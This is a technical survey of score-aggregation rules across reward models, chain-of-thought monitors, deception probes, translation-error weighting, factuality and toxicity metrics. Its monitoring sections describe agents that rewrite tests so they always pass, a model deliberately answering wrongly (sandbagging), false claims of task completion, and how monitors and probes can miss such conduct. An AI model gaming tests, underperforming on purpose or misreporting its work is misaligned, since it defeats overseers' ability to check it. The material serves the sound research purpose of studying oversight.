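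The lowest window also makes early stopping possible, as described earlier. The system sets the threshold for each question from the lowest-window scores of 16 finished traces and stops sampling once the votes largely agree. With the stricter of two settings, DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest rose from 86.7 to 92.5 percent with 78 percent fewer tokens. For Qwen3-32B on another contest, accuracy fell from 93.3 to 92.4 percent. A stopped trace can't correct an earlier error, so early stopping works best when many other traces can replace it.

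### Why best-of-N can reward ignoring flawed steps

Most of these comparisons count a choice as correct if the final answer is right. Suppose five of eight candidates reach the right answer, but only two of them by valid reasoning. A rule that ignores flawed steps gets full credit for choosing any of the five. A strict rule designed to choose one of the two gets no extra credit, and if its scorer wrongly marks steps in both as flawed, it may choose a wrong answer instead.

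The Qwen team had people check solutions that reached correct answers. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and this share was higher for harder problems. The team also measured how well process reward models (PRMs) could find the first error in a solution and compared the results with best-of-8 accuracy.

| Source of training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
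| Simulated continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Best-of-8 selection and error finding rank the labels in opposite orders. The differences are small for best-of-8 but large for error finding, even though the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others.

Choosing between PRMs by best-of-N accuracy can favor one that misses nearly all the errors in solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. On 521 such solutions, the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data located the error in about 4 percent of cases, and the one trained on human labels did so in about 33 percent. Yet with the last-score rule and the small generator, the Math-Shepherd model had the higher best-of-8 accuracy, 65.4 percent compared with 64.7 percent.

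If picking the solution with the highest last-step score works well in best-of-N, that is weak evidence that later steps repaired earlier errors, because the answers may have been right by luck. Lucky answers are fine for a developer who only needs correct final answers, but they matter if people will read the reasoning or if developers use the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which a later section covers.

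### A test that could settle it

A better test would include four kinds of solution:

- solutions with no errors
- solutions with an error that a later step corrects
- solutions with an uncorrected error but a right answer
- solutions with a wrong answer

People would mark each faulty step, say whether a later step corrects it, and note which steps the final answer depends on. The sets from Yang and colleagues already cover the first two groups, and the Qwen team's 521 cases come close to the third.

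Researchers would then train copies of one model on the same solutions, varying only whether the labels are human judgements of each step, soft labels or hard labels. They would apply every rule to every copy and measure separately whether the verdict predicts a right answer and whether it predicts a sound argument. They would compare solutions of similar length, because corrected solutions tend to be longer and length alone could otherwise help or hurt a rule.

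If the link between what a score means and which rule suits it is correct, the last score with soft labels should best predict right answers, but it should also accept many solutions from the third group. The minimum with human labels should reject both that group and the corrected solutions. A minimum restricted to the steps that support the answer should accept the corrected solutions and still reject the third group. If it doesn't, either the scorer or the record of which steps depend on which is too unreliable for a strict rule.

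The test would also need far more questions than a maths contest has. If two rules lead to different results on 10 percent of questions, it takes about 4,000 questions for a one-point difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error. With 30 questions, the difference would have to be almost 12 points.

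## Is one incriminating passage in a chain of thought enough?

A model that is about to deceive a user may state the plan in only one sentence out of thousands in its chain of thought. Averaging would dilute that sentence's score, which favours the worst-case rule. But chains of thought also contain quoted instructions, guesses about what the user wants, and bad options that the model goes on to reject. A scorer that reacts to a sentence's topic gives all of these high scores. The worst-case rule can then flag a model for something it decided not to do, just as in maths it can penalise a mistake that a later step corrects.

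### Raising an idea and acting on it

*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) separates these cases by labelling what each sentence does. It has different labels for calling a prompt harmful, looking for a harmless reading of it, stating an intention to comply, and giving details of a harmful method. Another label covers sentences that mention a risk while still giving harmful details, so a warning does not count as a refusal. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 reasoning traces into 16 categories, some of which cover steps that reduce harm.

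Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test, and we have two 100-sentence chains of thought. In the first, the agent writes: "I could change the test so that it always passes. That would be cheating. The user would think the bug was gone. I'll fix the function instead." In the second, it writes: "I could change the test so that it always passes. I'll do that."

A scorer for alarming topics might give the first three sentences of the rejection 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50, and the two sentences of the other chain 0.90 and 0.40. A scorer for intentions might give the suggestion 0.30 in both chains and "I'll do that" 0.90. Each scorer gives the remaining sentences 0.05.

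| Method | Idea rejected | Idea acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Topic scores, maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Topic scores, mean | 0.069 | 0.062 |
| Intention scores, maximum | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Intention scores, mean | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| Accurate whole-text reading | pass | flag |

With topic scores, the maximum doesn't distinguish the chains, and the mean ranks them in the wrong order because the rejection contains more alarming language than the decision to cheat. With intention scores, the maximum separates them clearly. One passage can therefore be enough if the scorer recognises a decision, which requires context. Whether "I'll do that" is harmless depends on the sentence before it. A probe gets some of this context from the activations, but a classifier that sees one sentence at a time gets none.

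A harder case is a chain in which the agent decides to change the test but drops the plan fifty sentences later. The maximum score still flags the chain. This is correct if the monitor is meant to detect whether the model ever forms such plans, but a false alarm if it is meant to stop harmful actions.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on a similar distinction, comparing harmful traces with "refusal twins" that contain a refusal either at the harmful step or where the evidence first appears. Each trace gets the highest suspicion score of any of its messages, on a scale that ends at 10. In one setting, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor, 63 percent of harmless traces scored 10. No threshold can separate these from harmful traces that also scored 10, so a monitor that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 63 percent.

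### A probe that follows the reasoning

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested whether a probe can predict a model's answer while the model is still reasoning. After every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, their probe estimates the probability that the final response will be harmful or, in the maths tests, that the final answer will be wrong. They call this series of estimates a *probe trajectory*.

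In an abstract of the study for ICML 2026, which covered four models and four datasets, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported near-random results for average and last-token pooling, and an AUROC of up to 0.95 for max pooling. In the corrected paper, they trace the failure of averaging to a rounding error, which weakens what had looked like strong evidence against averaging.

The average and last-token probes compute a number in the thousands for each class, and the prediction depends on a difference of about 1 between these numbers. The researchers had run the probes in a low-precision format that can only represent numbers of that size in steps of 8 to 16, so the difference was lost.

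The corrected version covers seven models: a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models. It uses six evaluation datasets, four on harmful content (WildGuardMix, Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat) and two on maths (GSM8K and MATH). The table shows AUROC for predicting harmful responses on WildGuardMix, averaged across the seven models and four kinds of training data.

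| Pooling | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.720 |
| Average | 0.913 |
| Maximum | 0.925 |

Last-token pooling did worse than both the maximum and the average in all 28 combinations. The maximum beat the average in 18 of them, but averaging produced the highest result, 0.974. When the researchers trained the probes by placing labelled examples in a fixed template, averaging was about 0.09 better on both Gemma models.

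Even the small overall lead may not come from pooling, because the max-pooling probe is a small neural network, while the other two fit a simpler statistical classifier at each layer. The study is good evidence for using the whole chain instead of one token, but weak evidence for preferring the maximum to the mean.

### A maximum that can go down

The study's max pooling also differs from the worst-case rule. The probe first turns the activations hᵢ at each token into a list of features φ(hᵢ). It then keeps the highest value of each feature so far and combines these values with learned weights:

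uₜ = max φ(hᵢ) over all tokens i up to t, taken separately for each feature

sₜ = w · uₜ + b

The weights w can be negative, so new evidence can lower the score. Suppose one feature detects a harmful plan and has a weight of 5, and another detects a refusal and has a weight of −6. With b = −2 and both features at 0, the probability of harm is 12 percent. When the plan appears, its feature rises to 1 and the probability rises to 95 percent. A refusal then lowers the probability to 5 percent, whereas the highest local score would have stayed at 95 percent.

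This probe can therefore learn to treat a rejected idea differently from an accepted one. One weakness is that its feature values never fall. If the model returned to the plan after refusing, both features in this example would already be at 1, so the score would stay at 5 percent. The real probe has many more features, some of which might detect the reversal.

### How the score changes over time

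The path of the score can also show whether a model dropped an idea. Chrabąszcz and colleagues summarised each trajectory with a set of features and gave these to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The features measure three main things:

- volatility, such as how often the score crosses its own average
- trend, such as its slope and its largest fall from a peak
- steady state, such as the last score and the ratio of the last score to the highest

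The last ratio is close to 1 if the score ends near its peak and close to 0 if the score falls far below an early peak. This ratio and the last score itself were among the most useful features for predicting harmful responses, so the score's final level provided information that its peak alone did not. Volatility mattered most for maths errors, and the two tasks shared none of their ten most useful features.

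These features helped most where the original probe was weak. Across the harm datasets, the probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in 34 of the 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, and in those 34 the features raised it by 0.217 on average. For the smaller Gemma model on Aegis, the probe scored 0.307, which is worse than guessing. Reversing its ranking would have given 0.693, but a random forest trained on WildGuardMix trajectories reached 0.802, so the trajectories contained more information than a reversed score.

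The gains in maths were less reliable. Within the same dataset, the features raised AUROC by 0.063 on problem types the classifier had not seen. They gave no gain for the five Qwen and Llama models when the classifier moved between GSM8K and MATH.

The most important cases for a monitor are those where the chain of thought looks safe but the response is harmful. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the original probe caught 38.4 percent of 508 such cases and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1 percent. The difference was not statistically significant.

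The study predicts whether another model, WildGuard, will label a response harmful, and does not test deception. Its predictions stopped improving after about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The study therefore provides little evidence about a plan that first appears late in a very long chain.

### Deception probes that average

Averaging is common in probes for deception. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B in 2025 that scores each token of a response and averages the scores, as described by Bajwa and Poesio (2026) in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) averages the activations over a reply before applying its lie detector.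 For a linear probe, averaging the activations and averaging the scores give the same result.

The Apollo training method helps explain why averaging works here. Each pair of examples contains the same true statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe reads only the statement, so it has to detect how the instruction changes the activations throughout the response. This signal is more spread out than a plan that takes up one sentence of a long chain.

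Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On deception data unlike the training data, averaging a logistic-regression probe's scores worked best, with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.571 for the same type of probe on the last token. Averaging also worked best on high-stakes conversations, with an AUROC of 0.774.

For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the two mean probes scored lowest. The replies followed a template and usually differed only in the final word, so averaging diluted that word's signal. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could learn to focus on the final word, which received 38 percent of the weight in one example.

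These results support choosing the aggregation rule based on where the evidence appears, but they don't cover long reasoning or taking the maximum score. The median deception example in the training data had only six tokens for the probe to score.

Changing which tokens a probe averages can reverse a result. In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, probes trained on role-playing responses were tested on detecting *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance) in 912 other responses. One probe averaged over the whole response and another over only the response's last four tokens. Replacing each response with a one-sentence template that kept only the selected answer raised the first probe's AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428 and lowered the second's from 0.577 to 0.385.

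The template also removed the reasoning that had justified the labels, and the confirmatory test used only one model. The experiment therefore can't show which change in the text caused the effect, or that either probe detects deception. It does show that "mean pooling" is an incomplete description unless researchers also report which tokens they averaged.

### Readers of the whole chain

A language model that reads the whole chain can take into account both an incriminating idea and its rejection. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested such monitors, mostly using GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Judges can miss things in long texts, but longer reasoning also tends to reveal more, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor in these tests.

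Their examples support both sides of the dispute. In one test, the model had a reason to hide its knowledge and wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." Those two sentences are enough for a verdict. In another chain of thought, from a coding task that the model could pass only by cheating, the model raised the idea of a trick and then called it "arguably cheating". The model could still use the trick after writing this, so its expression of doubt doesn't prove that it dropped the idea.

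Guan and colleagues also tested whether monitors confuse mentioning something with acting on it. In some tests they added a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed answer, and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the model. If a model picks the hinted answer 25 percent of the time without the hint and 85 percent of the time with it, at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71 percent of the matching answers, must be due to the hint. No one can tell which answers those are, so the researchers required the monitor to flag at least that share of the matching answers.

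A monitor could meet this requirement by flagging every chain that mentions the hint and ends in the hinted answer. To check for this shortcut, the researchers wrote chains that did both, even though the hint was not the reason for the answer. The monitor rarely flagged them. This is good evidence that a monitor that reads the whole chain can distinguish mentioning a hint from being influenced by it, although handwritten cases may be clearer than real ones.

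False alarms were a bigger problem in most of the misbehaviour tests, partly because of how the researchers defined misbehaviour. In two sabotage tests, the monitor often flagged models that had tried and failed to carry out a harmful task. The original labels counted these attempts as harmless, so the researchers removed some of these cases. Such flags are false alarms only if the monitor is meant to detect completed harm rather than harmful intent.

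No aggregation rule can find evidence that the chain of thought leaves out. In tests where tools failed, some models falsely claimed to have completed the task, and their reasoning showed no sign of this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for such gaps directly. A language model scores each chain for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the answer).

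Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared probes with language models that read the same chains of thought. The best of the three language models had an average AUROC of 0.82 for predicting harmful responses, about 0.1 below the pooled probes. But the language models were given only the chain of thought, while the probes also had activations from the prompt, so the gap doesn't show that reading is the weaker method.

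### Where readers and probes both struggle

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that are hard to solve by reading a chain of thought. They compared GPT-5.2 as a reader with three kinds of probe and with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF ignores word order, so it can't directly represent whether a rejection came before or after a decision.

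For most tasks, the score was the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases the method correctly passed. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Probes or TF-IDF beat the readers on six of the nine tasks, but no method was best on all nine.

The largest gap was in predicting whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on data unlike its training data. In the same setting, GPT-5.2 predicted an imminent stop in at least 93 percent of cases, although one occurred in only half.

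Two tasks come closer to judging motives. In one, a method had to tell whether a model had agreed with a user because of the user's stated opinion. On familiar data, a linear probe scored 0.81 and the best reader 0.83, but both kinds of method fell to about chance on a new topic. TF-IDF's score fell the least. In the other task, a method had to tell whether a professor's hint had influenced the answer. The readers scored highest on familiar data, at 0.77, and an attention probe scored highest on new data, at 0.67.

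The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. The attention probes learned their weights, another type of probe took the maximum of each feature, and the researchers tuned the linear probes' aggregation along with other settings. They also chose tasks on which GPT-5.2 did poorly, and none involves a deceptive plan. The results give us reason not to assume that a reader of the whole chain understands it, but they don't show that probes are better at detecting deception.

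### Labels that could decide the question

To decide between the rules, researchers would need chains of thought with two separate sets of labels. People would label each relevant sentence as a quotation, a suggestion, a rejection, a decision or a harmful step. Researchers would then use the model's actions to label whether it tried to carry out the harmful idea and whether it succeeded. *HarmThoughts* has sentence labels, but its traces average only 56 sentences. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its evaluations, which could supply some of the action labels.

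The most useful examples would be matched groups of chains in which the same harmful idea is rejected, acted on, or adopted and later dropped. Chains that only quote the idea would test for false alarms. Each group should cover a similar range of lengths, from dozens of sentences to thousands, and the important passage should appear at different points in the chains.

Researchers could then compare the mean, the maximum of topic scores, the maximum of intention scores and a whole-chain reader at the same false alarm rate. If the maximum of intention scores detects harmful actions as well as the reader does, one passage is usually enough. If it does worse mainly because it flags dropped plans, the verdict has to depend on later text too. If the reader misses more harmful actions as chains get longer but the maximum does not, a monitor could give the reader the highest-scoring passage and everything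 after it.

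## Are all errors equally serious? Evidence from factuality and toxicity

Suppose two medical texts make 50 claims each. The first gets one dose wrong, and the second gets five dates wrong. Their mean scores are 98 and 90 percent, so averaging favours the text that could poison somebody. Both texts fail a test that requires every claim to be correct. If a wrong dose has a weight of 25 and a wrong date a weight of 1, the penalties are 25 and 5, and the second text ranks higher.

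Those weights are only illustrative, but marks of 1 for right and 0 for wrong don't record how serious an error is, so neither the mean nor the worst case can reflect it. Suppose each local score measures harm, with 1 for the wrong dose and 0.04 for a wrong date. Both rules then rate the first text as worse, but they still disagree about whether small errors add up. Under the mean, 25 wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose, whereas the maximum always rates the wrong dose as worse, however many wrong dates there are.

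Most checkers' scores give the probability that a claim is wrong, so multiplying a score by the harm the error would cause gives an expected penalty. If a wrong dose has a harm weight of 25, a dose with a 10 percent chance of being wrong adds 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, more than a date that is almost certainly wrong.

### How MQM weights translation errors

Translation researchers have long weighted errors by severity. Their main scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for a large study of news translation. Professional translators highlighted the errors in each segment of a document and gave each one a category (mainly accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local conventions such as name formats) and a severity.

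| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral (a matter of taste) | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to mark up | 25 |

A segment's penalty is the sum of these weights, and a system's score is the average penalty over segments. Annotators marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, so the scheme works like a top-k rule within each segment.

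Other versions divide by length. *XToM* (2025) gives the general formula:

penalty per word = Σ (errors × severity weight × category weight) / number of words

score = (1 − penalty per word) × maximum score

In that paper, a translation passes if it scores at least 95. *LQM* (2026) weights minor, major and critical errors at 1, 5 and 25, and weights all categories equally.

Dividing the penalty by length dilutes errors in long texts again. With the LQM weights, one critical error lowers the score by 50 points in a translation of 50 words, 5 points in one of 500 and 1 point in one of 2,500. If the pass mark were 95, a 400-word text with one critical error would fail, while a 600-word text with the same error would pass. A developer who wants critical errors to count at any length needs a separate rule for them.

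### Choosing weights for stability

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. They chose 5 because it best balanced stability with the ability to tell systems apart, but nobody had measured whether a major error does five times as much damage as a minor one.

Later work chose weights in similar ways. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) compared four sets of weights for translations of user-generated text. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most stable ranking across resampled datasets, but the rank correlation was only 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for the other sets, which is a weak basis for preferring any of them.

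Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) weighted mild, moderate and severe medical harms 1:8:24 in *First, do NOHARM*. They searched a grid of weights for a region where small changes hardly affected model rankings, then took the lowest weights that met their stability target.

A ranking can be stable without being correct, as an alphabetical ranking of systems would be. Stability can rule out weights that make results depend on a few odd examples, but deciding how much a wrong dose should count relative to a wrong date requires evidence about harm.

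### Disagreement about what is serious

Even good weights need reliable severity labels. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, six professionals each annotated a similar number of Chinese-to-English translations. The most lenient gave an average penalty of 3.50, and the strictest gave 6.27.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) uses a public dataset that humans annotated in three rounds. It compares the errors marked in different rounds using F1, where 1 means perfect agreement. Human annotators reached 0.51 when the marked passages only had to overlap, 0.45 when both also had to be labelled "major", and 0.33 when both had to be labelled "minor".

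Annotators' agreement on which segments had no errors was only 0.10. The segments were mostly long, and annotators often disagreed about whether a slight imperfection in a good translation was an error. This matters most for a strict all-correct test, because one disputed imperfection changes the result. Under MQM, the same dispute changes the penalty by one point, while a dispute over whether an error is minor or major changes it by four.

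Language models did worse on minor errors than on major ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to human agreement on major errors, at 0.43, but reached only 0.17 on minor ones. Stronger models may do better, though an improvement is hard to show when the human labels differ so much.

Merging severity levels avoids some disputes. Freitag and colleagues dropped MQM's "critical" level because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) combines critical and significant errors in radiology reports for much the same reason. But a life-threatening mistake then counts the same as one that merely changes treatment.

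In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), having translators revise existing annotations raised agreement between separate groups of annotators. But the translators kept more than expected of the false errors the researchers had planted, so revision doesn't remove every mistake.

Doctors seem to agree more, but the measure of agreement is loose. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action on a nine-point scale, and 95.5 percent of the ratings for appropriate and inappropriate actions counted as concordant. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action count as concordant, even though they correspond to mild, moderate and severe harm if a model omits it. The result therefore shows that the physicians agreed well on whether to take an action, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on how harmful omitting it would be. To address this, Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only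 if all three physicians rated it so.

Using a language model instead of people to rate errors can change how much weight each type of error gets without anyone noticing. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared human and model ratings of image descriptions containing mistakes. When the image was visible, people rated descriptions with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than those with a wrong age. GPT-4o rated the two almost equally.

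### How much weighting changes a ranking

The weights matter in the translation data of Freitag and colleagues, who ranked ten translations for each language pair, including some by people. Ranking by major errors alone swaps only one neighbouring pair in each list, but ranking by minor errors alone reorders much of the Chinese-to-English list, where one of the human translations falls from second place to last.

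The published averages also let us estimate roughly how the systems would rank if major errors counted the same as minor ones. For Chinese to English, the top two and bottom two systems stay in place, but the six between them change order. The scores of those six differ by about 8 percent with the original weights and about 3 percent with equal weights. Weighting therefore mainly affects the order of systems with similar scores.

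In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) directly compared weighted and unweighted counts. Their metric for chest X-ray reports gives urgent findings a weight of 1, other findings that affect treatment 0.5, findings of little consequence 0.25 and expected or benign ones 0. The weight can depend on the patient, since calcium in the aorta is normal at age 75 but may require action at 25.

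Six radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in reports on 50 cases. Kendall's tau between their counts and the metric's plain error counts was 0.72 to 0.74 across four sets of reports, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. With weighted counts, it was 0.77 to 0.80.

The gain is small for a sample of 50 cases, and the confidence intervals overlap. On one set, an older metric's unweighted count also beat the weighted one, 0.80 to 0.78. The radiologists' figure counts all significant errors equally, so a metric scores well on this test mostly by ignoring trivial errors. The test can't show whether an urgent finding should count twice as much as a less urgent one.

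Other clinical benchmarks test only small changes to their weights. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) scores systems that advise on cancer drugs. It gives the largest weight, 0.30, to the error of approving a therapy that the evidence does not support. Moving any weight up or down by 0.05 left the ranking of all nine systems unchanged, but this doesn't show whether equal weights would change it.

Wu and colleagues report a severity-weighted F1 score and a worst-case measure restricted to severe errors, the share of cases in which a model's advice could cause severe harm. That share ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent, compared with 37 percent for doing nothing. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, so weighting only the claims a text contains would miss most of them.

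### Equal error rates, different errors

Two models can make equally many errors and still differ in how bad those errors are. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested 21 open-weight models on 10,000 questions and rated each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). The paper describes the serious errors with a formula from earthquake research:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b·m

N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b measures how quickly N(m) falls as m rises, so a small b means that severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6 percent, but b was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. These values imply that each extra point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

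The general idea is plausible, but the estimates are fragile. When Wang reduced the nine severity levels to five, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original. A simpler measure, the share of errors that are severe, was almost unrelated to b. Wang reports 85 pairs of models with similar error rates but clearly different b using human scores, and only 31 using language-model scores. The lower figure is safer because the human ratings cover only 15 of the 21 models, with about 35 answers each.

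### Errors in the claim that matters most

How serious an error is can also depend on the question. If somebody asks which tribe Geronimo belonged to, naming the wrong tribe ruins the answer, however accurate the rest is. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* tests this on 6,733 questions. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each, then falsified the most important piece of information and changed as little else as possible. It also labelled each claim as vital, okay or less important. The table shows percentages before and after the change.

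| Measure | One right answer: before | After | Open-ended: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, all | 82.6 | 76.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Supported claims, vital only | 72.8 | 48.7 | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 89.5 | 52.7 | 73.8 |

The plain average falls by five or six points, little more than the effect of one claim in a typical answer of 22 to 29 claims. Applying a worst-case rule to the vital claims produces the largest change. However, this rule also flags 45 percent of the original answers to questions with one right answer, and more than half of those to open-ended questions. Some of those flags may be correct, because the original answers can contain errors of their own.

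The labels work less well for open-ended questions. A biography has no single key fact, and GPT-4o marked about 11 claims per answer as vital, compared with about four for questions with one right answer. The paper considers weighting every claim by its importance but leaves open where the weights should come from.

Jafari and colleagues weight each reference fact using the language-model ratings described earlier. Their weighted recall is the total weight of the facts an answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the reference facts. They found that models generally cover the most important facts better than the full list, so plain recall understates how completely answers cover those facts.

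*MAD-Fact* (2025) instead asks three strong models the same question and gives a claim more weight if more of them mention it. This measures how standard a claim is, which can differ from how much harm it would do if it were wrong. An invented dose is unlikely to match anything the three models wrote, so it may get a low weight.

Another approach separates false claims from unsupported ones. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of supported facts by one minus the share that the reference contradicts. An answer with eight supported facts and two that the reference neither supports nor contradicts scores 0.80. If the reference contradicts those two, the score falls to 0.64. But the measure gives every contradiction the same weight, whether it concerns a side effect or a minor detail. Two medical experts agreed on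 only 69 percent of the labels for this measure, even though the labels did not require them to judge how serious an error was.

### What readers' overall judgments follow

An early comparison of aggregation rules with human verdicts on whole texts comes from SummaC, a 2022 method by Philippe Laban and colleagues for evaluating summaries. SummaC compares every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source document, combines the scores for each summary sentence, and then combines those results across the summary. Laban and colleagues tried the minimum, mean and maximum at both steps. The best combination took the maximum over source sentences, since one supporting sentence is enough, and then the mean over summary sentences.

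The second choice is surprising, because one false sentence makes a summary inconsistent with its source, which suggests taking the minimum. A likely explanation is that the mean reduces noise in the scores. Summaries also tend to be short, so a single bad sentence still lowers the mean noticeably. The result is therefore poor evidence for averaging over hundreds of sentences.

Serious errors seem to dominate professionals' overall ratings. In the translation study, a separate group of professional translators rated each segment as a whole from 0 to 6. For English to German, their average ratings ranked the ten translations in the same order as major errors alone did. The orders also match for Chinese to English, except that two systems tie in the ratings. Weighting all errors equally would match the Chinese-to-English ratings less well.

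This holds only for averages over more than a thousand segments. For individual segments, the correlation between the ratings and MQM was about 0.5. Crowd workers' ratings also gave very different rankings from the professionals', so the answer depends on whose judgment a developer wants to match.

Evidence from long answers is thinner. *MAD-Fact* compares its weighted F1 score with two people's ratings of answers to 50 questions and reports a correlation of 0.70. That correlation appears to be calculated across nine models, which would give it a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.93. The comparison doesn't include an unweighted F1 score, so it can't show that the weights helped.

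Baharoon and colleagues collected overall quality ratings from three radiologists for 100 pairs of reports, and CRIMSON agreed with their preferences better than earlier metrics did. This is closer to the test needed, but CRIMSON also differs from those metrics in how it finds errors and uses patient information, so the weights may not explain its closer agreement.

### Longer answers are slightly less accurate

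Longer answers give a model more chances to make a grave mistake, and a smaller share of their claims is accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. Their checker compared each fact with a Wikipedia page and, if the page did not support the fact, with the results of one Google search. The checker agreed with human judgments on 89 percent of 786 facts.

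As biographies grew from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported facts fell from 94.5 to 90.5 percent. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent. Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Earlier errors cause later ones.** An unsupported fact made the next one slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect disappeared after that. When the researchers falsified the opening sentence, accuracy in the rest of the biography hardly changed (91.2 percent, compared with 90.8).
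- **Long contexts confuse the model.** The researchers asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after an unrelated section of varying length. Its accuracy stayed between about 92 and 93 percent.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** Writing 400 words on one part of a person's life gave lower accuracy than writing 200 words on each of two parts. The difference was 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the parts.

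The third explanation has the best support, though only for one model that is now old. It also fits one of their examples, in which a 200-word biography of an Indian judge gave the wrong year for a promotion that the 100-word version had dated correctly.

A four-point fall in the mean can accompany a much larger fall in the share of error-free texts. Suppose the short biography has 12 facts, the long one has 60, and errors are independent. The chance of an error-free text then falls from 51 to 0.25 percent. If accuracy had stayed at 94.5 percent, that chance would still have fallen to 3.4 percent, so most of the drop comes from having more facts.

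Zhao and colleagues did not measure the severity of errors. A severity-weighted score might hardly fall if the extra errors are mostly wrong years and minor posts, but it could fall faster than the plain mean if longer medical answers add errors about doses and drug interactions.

### Toxicity scores for long texts

Toxicity classifiers raise the same problem, because their scores usually don't measure severity. Google's Perspective API, a widely used classifier, estimates the probability that a reader would find a comment toxic, so a crude insult can score higher than a veiled threat. Taking the highest score in a text therefore selects the sentence most likely to be seen as toxic, which may not be the most harmful one.

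Perspective can score both a whole text and each of its sentences, and the whole-text score need not equal any average or the maximum of the sentence scores. It can be lower than the highest sentence score because harmless text dilutes the abuse, or because the context shows that the writer is quoting someone. It can also be higher, because sentences that may seem harmless alone can form a threat together, such as "I know where you live" and "Your daughter finishes school at three."

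The remedy in *LongGuard* is to score smaller pieces of a document and take the worst score. This should work for an abusive sentence buried in a long document if the sentence is recognisable as abusive without the rest.

Some abuse can't be traced to particular words. In a 2021 shared task on *toxic spans*, annotators were asked to mark the exact words that made online comments toxic. In some toxic comments there was nothing to mark, because the toxicity came from the overall message, as in sarcasm about a group of people. A maximum over word or sentence scores can miss such comments even if every local score is accurate.

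### Expected maximum toxicity

A common toxicity measure for language models, *expected maximum toxicity*, takes the maximum across separate outputs rather than within one text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) has a model continue each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation. The measure is the highest of the 25 toxicity scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A second measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores is 0.5 or higher.

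Suppose one model's continuations all score 0.30, while another's score 0.05 in 24 cases and 0.95 in one. The second model has a lower mean (0.086 versus 0.30) but a higher expected maximum (0.95 versus 0.30). The expected maximum therefore suits a developer who worries about the worst thing a model will write in repeated use.

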